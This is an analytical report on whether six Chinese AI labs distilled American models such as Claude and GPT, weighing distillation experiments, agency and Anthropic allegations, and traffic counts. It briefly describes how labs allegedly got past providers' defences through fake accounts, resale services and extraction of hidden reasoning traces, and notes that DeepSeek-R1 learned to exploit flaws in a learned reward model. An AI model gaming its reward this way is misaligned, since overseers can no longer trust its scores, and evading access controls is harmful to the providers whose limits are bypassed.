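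None of this helps show whether the labs copied or worked independently, because two models of the same design do the same arithmetic to produce a token, regardless of how they learned to program.

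## What can a lab gain by training on another model's outputs?

Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers can quickly bring it close to the stronger model's level on the skills those answers cover. In a DeepSeek test, a medium-sized model trained this way scored 26 points higher on a mathematics exam than it did after reinforcement learning (RL) alone. A much larger model did no better when trained on the same answers than with RL. No lab seems to have published a similar test on a current frontier model, so estimates of the benefit for such models rest on smaller experiments and practitioners' judgement.

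### From prompts to a trained model

A lab that distils another model starts with prompts, often around a million. It sends them to that model and saves the answers, with the reasoning traces if it can get them. It then discards bad examples, fine-tunes its own model on the rest and continues training with reinforcement learning.

Lambert writes that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested each step of the process in more than 1,000 experiments. Each time, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. The best source of programming questions led to an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Using two good sources instead of 16 added another 5 points, but filtering out doubtful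 answers brought no significant gain.

A lab that copies therefore still has to choose good questions, but a teacher model can help with that too. Guha and colleagues used OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model to pick out the hardest programming problems.

Reasoning traces matter because a model trained only on final answers gets no practice at the steps that lead to them. American companies generally hide the full traces, so a lab that wants them has to work around the API's intended behaviour. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces.

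### Why text is worth less than probabilities

Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher gives "so" a 60% probability of being the next word, "but" 30% and "wait" 10%. The teacher's owner can train a student on all three numbers, but an outsider using the API sees only the word the software happened to pick.

Let $p_t$ be the teacher's probabilities at position $t$, $q_t$ the student's, and $y_t$ the token in the teacher's answer. The outsider and the owner train the student to minimise different quantities:

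$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q_t(y_t) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{probabilities}} = -\sum_t \sum_y p_t(y)\,\log q_t(y)$$

Averaged over many answers, training on the teacher's text pushes the student in the same direction as training on the teacher's full output probabilities. But each answer carries much less information than the probabilities do. Long answers also rarely share the same preceding text, so the student usually sees only one of the teacher's possible next words at each point. A lab that sees only the text therefore needs far more examples to learn the same thing.

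Another disadvantage of training on text is that the student is trained to continue the teacher's writing, but in use it has to continue its own, including mistakes the teacher would never make. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token, which reduces this mismatch, according to *Latent-MOPD* (2026). The version in *SAIL* (2026) can't use Claude or GPT as a teacher because it needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary and compatible tokens between the two models.

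But a lab can also distill its own models. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the Chinese company Xiaomi used RL to train specialists in different fields, then used them as teachers to score a single student model's answers. The student matched or beat the best specialist in most fields, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). For its successor, MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a reward for the final result so that no single teacher's ability would limit the student, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains. Distillation can therefore be central to a Chinese lab's training without involving an American model.

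### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT mostly captured its style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

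Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question, the models quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on a test of those questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models should work on better base models instead of trying to imitate ChatGPT broadly.

DeepSeek got much better results two years later, with stronger base models, full reasoning traces and about 29 times as much data. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3 without any example answers, using problems whose answers software could check. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and it earned rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. Over 10,400 steps its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics exam for strong secondary-school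 students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This model, R1-Zero, had learned to check its work and try other approaches, but its traces were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model, trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples and ran RL again. It then used the partly trained model to generate a much larger set of examples, keeping only correct solutions to the reasoning problems. Adding writing and other general tasks brought the set to 804,745 examples and about 4.3 billion tokens.

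DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on this set without RL. It also trained one of the base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table compares the results, in percent, with those for DeepSeek's much larger base model.

| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
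| Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on DeepSeek's examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | RL alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT on the same examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Complete R1 training | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, although R1 has 671 billion parameters. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the same model scored 33 points below R1.

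Epoch AI writes in a note that these students had access to R1's token probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning, with two or three passes through the saved examples. The experiment therefore shows what a lab can achieve with text alone, provided the text includes the reasoning, which makes it more relevant to the dispute than Epoch's note implies.

DeepSeek-V3 gained much less from the examples. Fine-tuning on them gave almost the same AIME score as RL alone, a lower science score and a higher programming score. Some of the programming gain may come from the software tasks that DeepSeek added to the set. The examples probably helped Qwen2.5-32B more mainly because the teacher was further ahead of it. The partly trained model that supplied the reasoning examples scored 74.0% on AIME, far above Qwen2.5-32B's score after RL but slightly below R1-Zero's. A large Chinese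 model could still gain a lot from an American teacher that is well ahead of it.

A student model can also outperform its teacher. DeepSeek-V3 scored 78.1% after fine-tuning on examples from a model that scored 74.0%, perhaps because DeepSeek had filtered out incorrect solutions. At the American lab Anthropic, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Opus. In Interconnects, Lambert attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus within the company.

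Other models had some influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check that RL could produce reasoning without such help, it used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A newer Qwen model of the same size scored 55.5% after training on DeepSeek's examples. RL can teach a small model to reason, but training it on a good model's outputs is much more effective.

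### The strongest model isn't always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Models trained on QwQ's outputs scored an average of 1.9 points higher on programming questions and 2.6 points higher on mathematics questions than models trained on R1's. Yet R1 itself outscored QwQ on several tests, including one of science and engineering problems where it led by 23 points. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a much worse teacher than either, and its students' averages were 11 to 15 points lower.

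A teacher model's writing style may matter as much as its accuracy. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compares a wider range of teachers and notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss models write concise reasoning traces, while R1's are more detailed.

Guha and colleagues then used QwQ to generate 1.2 million examples. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained with SFT alone, scored 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. It also beat Nvidia's slightly larger Nemotron Nano, which was also trained with RL, across 12 tests.

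These results weaken the assumption that a Chinese lab needs the newest Claude or GPT model as its teacher. An older or smaller model may work better, and it could be an open-weight Chinese one. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify and experiment with them.

### What RL adds after the copying

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle published the data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which Lambert worked on, so the model is useful for separating the stages of training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the reasoning version on about 2.25 million examples, and most of the reasoning traces came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This American model therefore learned much of its reasoning from Chinese ones. Its developers filtered out traces that contained too many Chinese characters or expressed Chinese political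 values. For the version without reasoning traces, they also used answers from OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

The 32-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage were:

| Test | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
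| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

In mathematics and programming, the model had most of its final score after SFT, but RL nearly doubled its score for following precise instructions. The longer RL run took another 21 days on 224 chips, and the model was still improving when the developers ran out of compute.

Copying had stopped helping before then. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model further on traces from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, it got worse. But those traces were still useful for preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When the researchers paired them with worse traces from a tiny Qwen model, scores on mathematics and programming rose by 4 to 6 points.

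### The argument for a large gain

Epoch AI bases its estimate of several-fold compute savings partly on DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into the Qwen models. The distilled models reached their science scores with several times less pretraining compute than they would otherwise have needed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.

Much of that gain on MATH comes from learning to reason, which the model could also have learned through RL, without a teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 94.3% on this test after distillation, but the same base model reached 91.6% with RL alone. Distillation has a clearer advantage over RL on AIME and in programming.

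The second piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which did well against Qwen3-32B after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats this reduction as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, since other parts of the training recipe also helped. The final Olmo model also didn't quite match Qwen3-32B: it won on seven of 16 tests and trailed by about 10 points in graduate-level science.

Epoch's third example is OpenAI's mini models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. But OpenAI could train on the probabilities the larger models gave every possible next token, not just on the text they produced.

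All three examples involve fairly small students. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's flagships have more than a trillion parameters, so Epoch's figures may not apply to them. Limited student capacity, one of the usual constraints on distillation, also matters less at that size. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% on AIME, but a flagship has ample capacity to learn from a teacher's outputs.

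The gain can be especially large when a lab enters a new field. Lambert writes in Interconnects that distilling some data from a frontier model can produce "massive performance boosts" when a lab has no complete training process of its own for a skill. His example is CritPt, a test of physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect suitable problems, get a frontier model's solutions and fine-tune on those as a first step.

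Another model's outputs cost little to buy. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, the number of tokens DeepSeek used to train its student models would cost about $86,000. DeepSeek put the cost of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at $202,000, excluding failed experiments and staff.

### The argument for a limited gain

Lambert's main objection is that RL now contributes much more to the best models than it used to, and a lab can't run it on someone else's answers. The method DeepSeek used for R1 shows why. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, and the software compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt $i$ with the group's average:

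$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The calculation compares the student model's own attempts, so it corrects the student's habits. Claude's answer to the same question might be excellent, but it wouldn't show which of those habits lead to mistakes.

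A researcher at an AI company that also distils other models goes further, arguing that getting a model to solve its first few problems rarely holds RL back. In the researcher's view, it is harder to build a wide range of practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, and verifiers, the programs that decide whether an attempt succeeded. A lab has to develop those skills itself. If it lost access to American models, it could start by generating many attempts with its own model and fine-tuning on the successful ones.

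DeepSeek's experience supports the emphasis on verifiers. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero's success depended heavily on reliable rewards. When they used a learned model to reward R1 for helpful answers, R1's rewards kept rising while its results on programming problems fell, because it had learned to exploit that model's flaws. They therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of training.

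The same researcher compares copying with the Western labs' practice of paying companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in mathematics, science, medicine and finance to solve problems and write out their reasoning. This business is worth billions of dollars. Chinese labs could do the same, but even at $20 per solution, 800,000 solutions would cost $16 million. On this argument, distillation saves Chinese labs money on solutions they could get elsewhere.

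### Does a teacher also help with RL?

The argument for a limited gain treats SFT and RL as more separate than they are. RL learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every reward is the same. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would get a usable signal from only 1.6% of its groups. If a teacher's examples raised the success rate to one in 20, that share would rise to 56%, and the lab would waste far less compute at the start of RL.

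How much a lab gains from a teacher model's outputs depends on what its base model can already do. DeepSeek-V3's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any RL, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. In a field such as research-level physics, where a model may fail almost every time, RL might be affordable only if the model first trains on a teacher's examples. A lab could also start with easier problems, but it would have to find or write them.

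A lab can also use the teacher model as a grader. Interconnects quotes Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers against written criteria for reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts this had much effect, because grading with a top model is messy and expensive and the number of exchanges was small.

The cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Grading one attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 might take 8,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, at a cost of 4 cents. Grading all 5.3 million would cost about $213,000, roughly as much as the RL itself. A well-funded lab could pay that, though it would have to get millions of requests past the American company's defences.

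A simpler method would be to have the teacher grade a sample and then train a grader on the results. DeepSeek trained its own helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, and V3 judged each pair four times, making about 264,000 judgements in total. A few hundred thousand exchanges with Claude could therefore matter more than their number suggests. It is unknown whether a grader trained on Claude's grades would be harder to exploit than DeepSeek's own.

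Teacher models can also help build verifiers. The Olmo team used test cases written by GPT-4.1 to check programming answers. But DeepSeek had its own older model, V2.5, write test cases and checked them against solutions known to be right or wrong. A lab with a reasonably good model of its own can do much of this without a foreign teacher.

### An experiment that would measure the gain

A lab could measure the gain by training two copies of the same frontier-sized base model, one starting with an American model's traces and the other with the lab's own successful attempts. Both would then go through RL with the same tasks and verifiers, and the lab would test them on private questions throughout. The saving from distillation would be the difference in the total compute the two copies needed to reach the same score. A third copy, trained on solutions written by human experts, would test whether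 they can replace the American model as the teacher.

DeepSeek's comparison of R1-Zero with the fine-tuned V3 comes closest to answering this question at a large scale, but it dates from January 2025 and the teacher was DeepSeek's own model. The 2026 papers on distillation address narrower questions. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* compares teachers for five Qwen and Llama base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Xiaomi used its own specialist models as teachers.

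Microsoft recently trained a model to reason without using a teacher's traces, which is half of the experiment. Even that half is now hard to do cleanly, because reasoning traces are so common online that a model can pick some up in pretraining. A lab would have to filter them out of the pretraining text or use a base model trained before they spread.

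## How strong is the evidence that the six firms copied, and how much?

The evidence of copying is fairly strong for five of the six firms and thin for StepFun, though nearly all of it comes from the accusers. By mid-2026 Chinese labs were sending Claude enough requests to build very large training sets, but the published counts combine requests for training data with requests for other uses. The claim that copying was the core of the firms' development has much less support, and some details in the agencies' advisory can't be right.

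### What did the agencies allege about each company?

The NSA, CISA and FBI name the American models that each company allegedly used, and in most cases what it wanted from them.

| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 | training V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | since mid-2025 | 18, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 | training Kimi K2 and K3 |
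| Alibaba | late 2025 | GPT-5 and several versions of Claude | software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | several versions of Claude and Gemini | reasoning and software engineering in its M2 model |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | nine versions of Claude and GPT | coding and agentic work in its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | building its models |

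The agencies and the American labs also allege that the firms got round the limits on who may use these models.

The agencies published no records to support the lists, which contain some odd entries. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs would be poor training data for mathematics or software engineering. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" appear as separate models, although the first is a nickname for the second. These entries suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much checking, though they don't show that Moonshot didn't copy.

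### Do the dates fit?

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the American models it allegedly used to train them came out later. For each American model, the table lists the first version of V3 or R1 released at least four weeks afterward, counting V3.1 and V3.2 as versions of V3.

| American model | Released | First DeepSeek version it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
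| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

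The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't the exact names of any OpenAI models. They are probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, though the first could be GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

Of the models on the list, the original V3 and R1 could therefore have learned only from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini. OpenAI didn't train any of these to write long reasoning traces. It did train o1 to do so, and when R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, as Interconnects recounts. But o1 isn't on the agencies' list, so the list doesn't support the theory that R1 got its reasoning from an American model. The agencies' complaint about the $5.6 million training cost is also limited, because that figure covers only the original V3. DeepSeek finished that model in 2024, so the figure can't have left out the cost of Claude, Gemini and Grok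 data from 2025.

DeepSeek could have trained a later version, R1-0528, on Gemini's outputs, and another, V3.2, on those of any model in the table. But Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until 29 September 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used it by mid-2025. Either the period or the list is wrong. The agencies may have combined evidence from a longer period and attributed it to DeepSeek's two best-known models.

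The MiniMax allegation has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models M2 allegedly learned from, until November. Only a later version of M2 could have learned from it.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had at most six and a half weeks to use its data. Lambert concludes from the timing that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher model.

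Fable 5 cannot have played a large role in K3's early training, because Moonshot must have finished most of the pretraining of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model before Fable 5 was available. But a lab that already has its prompts can collect new answers in days, and extending the RL run for the American model Olmo 3 added only three weeks. Labs can also switch quickly to copying a different model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable 5 data and used some of it in a late round of fine-tuning.

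Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a distillation campaign by Moonshot against Opus, the tier below Fable. The report's only distillation case involving Fable or the more powerful Mythos models was an attempt on Fable by Z.AI, which gave up and switched to other models. A good deal of K3's ability could therefore come from Claude even if the agencies named the wrong version.

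When the White House first made the Fable accusation in July, researchers objected that it had given no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The first objection is sound, but K3's innovations are only weak evidence against copying, because a lab can both innovate and copy.

### How many exchanges did the American labs count?

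The company-by-company counts come from Anthropic and cover only Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges since April through about 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

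The September figures were much higher. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July and 3.4 million from Z.AI in 17 days of June and July. It gave no new figure for MiniMax and didn't mention StepFun.

Other American companies have made the same general charge. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google published a threat tracker on the subject earlier in the year, according to Anthropic.

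Alibaba's June and September figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure covers 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an analysis by the American think tank SCSP. Alibaba averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day in that period. To reach 151 million by the end of July, it would have had to average more than 2 million a day over the next eight weeks. Either its use of Claude more than tripled, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it.

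### How much training data would that make?

An exchange can be a one-line question or a request to work through a long program, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell how much text the labs collected. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February total at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of it collected by MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought making it ten times larger would be very reasonable.

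The same assumption gives these totals for all of Anthropic's counts:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
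| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 120–300 billion |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |

Alibaba's total would be 75 to 190 times the size of Olmo 3's set, and 10% to 25% of all the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. A lab would have no obvious use for that much fine-tuning data, so probably either most of these tokens were never used for training or the average exchange was much shorter than Lambert assumed. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" fits an average closer to 1,000 tokens, though they may not have meant it that precisely. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected about 150 billion, still more than seven times Olmo 3's set.

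Agentic work could explain some of the excess. A coding agent sends the model a new request at every step, and each request repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds $a$ tokens, a session of $n$ steps processes

$$a + 2a + \dots + na = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,a$$

tokens but contains only $na$ tokens of different text. The total overstates the useful text by a factor of $(n+1)/2$. Claude Fable 5 took an average of 67 steps on one test of office work, which would make the factor 34. If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from sessions that long, they would amount to about 2.3 million tasks and 45 to 110 billion tokens of different text. Even in this extreme case, Alibaba would have had more than enough for a large fine-tuning set.

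Labs also use Claude to process data they already have. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Z.AI in ten days of June, and says most of them went into cleaning up reasoning traces that Z.AI had already collected. A lab that sends the same trace through Claude several times adds to the exchange count each time but ends up with one training example.

Some of the traffic had other purposes. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and research model designs, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own software. Programmers everywhere use Claude this way. If 10,000 engineers each ran a coding agent for 160 steps a day, they would generate about as many exchanges as Alibaba did. Anthropic doesn't say what share of Alibaba's total was ordinary engineering, but at least part of the traffic went into training,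 because Anthropic describes a system that saved Claude's reasoning and converted it into SFT data for Qwen.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the answers for training. If it had kept up that rate from May to July, forwarded requests would have made up about 12% of its 23 million exchanges.

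The counts could also be too low. They leave out GPT, Gemini and Grok, along with any use of Claude that Anthropic failed to detect or trace. They also miss conversations that a lab bought from someone else. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese company outside the six, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors.

### Can the models themselves show whom they learned from?

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude. Lambert sees this as a side effect of supervised fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, which teaches a model clusters of tokens that regularly appear together. He thinks the behavior probably comes from training on Claude's reasoning traces, not just its final answers.

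This is reasonable evidence that Claude's text got into the training data, but not that there was much of it, since a model might pick up a name from a small part of its examples. The text could also have come from the web, where conversations with Claude circulate. Answers from OpenAI's models got into V3's pretraining data the same way.

Anthropic's September allegations add another possible explanation. If Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding requests to Claude, a service that identified itself as Claude may have been correct. A researcher can rule this out by downloading the model's weights and running them independently, but not by testing the company's own service, where the answers could come from Claude or from a model that learned from it.

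Comparisons of writing style have the same problem and others. Two models can sound alike because both learned from a third. Olmo 3, for example, could resemble any model that its Chinese teacher models had copied, even if its developers had never used that model. A lack of resemblance is also weak evidence that a lab didn't copy, because the lab can delete every mention of Claude from its data or have another model rewrite the copied answers. Style can suggest which models to investigate, but it is a poor measure of how much a lab copied.

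For the original R1, the most detailed evidence is DeepSeek's own paper, which Nature published in September 2025. DeepSeek describes generating R1's reasoning examples with its own models and says it added no synthetic data to V3's pretraining. Nothing on the agencies' list contradicts this account of R1's reasoning. But the statement about pretraining doesn't cover the SFT that turned V3 into a chatbot, where GPT-4o's answers would have been most useful. The paper also can't rule out copying in the later versions of V3 and R1, the ones that could have learned from most of the models on the list.

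### How have the companies replied?

The firms have said little beyond Moonshot's statement in July that K3's gains came from its architecture. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when the state newspaper Global Times covered Anthropic's letter in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic included SenseTime among the seven Chinese labs it accused.

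The companies' silence isn't much evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible American sanctions has good reasons to let its government respond. But neither the companies nor the Chinese ministries have offered another explanation for the traffic, such as ordinary coding by employees.

Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked it, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, Moonshot still wanted the outputs of American models four months after it released K3.

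### How far can the accusers be trusted?

Anthropic competes with these companies, whose models often cost less. It wrote in its February post that it has consistently supported export controls. It also argued that people wrongly take the Chinese labs' rapid progress as evidence that the controls don't work, because they can't see how much of that progress comes from distillation. A high estimate of copying therefore helps Anthropic's case for restricting chips as well as its case against its rivals. OpenAI has a similar commercial interest, and the three agencies belong to a government that is trying to preserve America's lead.

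Anthropic has described its evidence but not released it. In February it said it had attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence can identify a company quite reliably, but it is less clear when several labs share intermediaries. Anthropic says some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Its case against MiniMax in September was more indirect. It inferred that a resale service linked to MiniMax existed to collect training data, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

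Outsiders can't check any of these attributions. Even SCSP, which wants the United States to protect its lead, calls the earlier figures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it doesn't give the results, which would help to show how much the copying mattered.

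There are still good reasons to believe copying took place. The September report is embarrassing for Anthropic, because it shows that Chinese labs repeatedly got past the company's defences and obtained reasoning it was trying to hide. The report is also specific enough for the accused companies to dispute. For example, it counts 770,609 exchanges in one part of Z.AI's operation. OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the agencies allege that Google's and xAI's models were copied too. For StepFun, however, the public case is little more than one sentence in the advisory.

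### Was copying the core of their development?

The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that the firms depended on copying, but a big company can afford a very large campaign without depending on it. Even 3.8 trillion output tokens would cost about $76 million at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million. Alibaba plans to invest around $18 billion a year in AI, more than 200 times as much.

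Anthropic's description of how the labs used Claude is better evidence than how much they used it. Anthropic says Z.AI had Claude judge its models' outputs, filter training data, write practice tasks, supply solutions and build the tests that check them. It says Alibaba used Claude to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. Sceptics of distillation say a lab must build such tasks and tests itself. If Claude did most of that work at Z.AI, it played a large part in how Z.AI trained its models. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work Claude did, and some of the uses it describes are ordinary for a coding assistant.

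Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has shown what share of any model's training data came from American models, or how much worse the model would have been without that data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI industry. Lambert doubted in Interconnects that distillation is crucial, but he wrote in February, before Anthropic reported the much larger summer figures.

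Those figures cover exchanges that came too late to explain some of the disputed models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already out in April 2026, but the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek date from July. The only earlier count is the 150,000 from February, which Lambert thought would have a negligible effect on V4. DeepSeek may have used Claude more between February and April, or relied on other American models, but the published counts don't show that copying was central to V4 Pro. Most of Z.AI's counted traffic probably also came too late for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. The summer exchanges are more relevant to later models, including GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

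## How much of the catching up can each explanation account for?

If American compute and methods keep improving at a plausible rate, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good algorithms and data would trail them by about 11 months. Chinese labs have trailed by seven months on average, so efficiency and copying together have to account for about four months. Either distillation or good engineering could account for that much by itself. Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier than the average, which probably took both.

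### How much is there to explain?

Models of AI progress usually divide it into growing compute and improving algorithms, and much better algorithms can make up for a shortage of compute, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. Distillation works through data, so it needs a term of its own:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{gains from algorithms} \times \text{gains from data}$$

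The last term includes data that came from other companies' models.

Suppose the effective compute of the best American models grows $g$-fold each year. A Chinese model that trails by $L$ months then has $g^{L/12}$ times less of it than the current American leader. If the Chinese lab has $G$ times less physical compute, its algorithms and data together must be better than the leader's by a factor of

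$$R = \frac{G}{g^{L/12}}$$

For example, if American labs' physical compute quadruples every year and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, $g$ is 12. These growth rates are round assumptions, not measurements. At that rate, Epoch AI's average lag of seven months amounts to a shortfall of $12^{7/12}$, or about 4.3 times. With the tenfold compute gap in Epoch AI's April analysis, $R$ is 10 divided by 4.3, or about 2.3.

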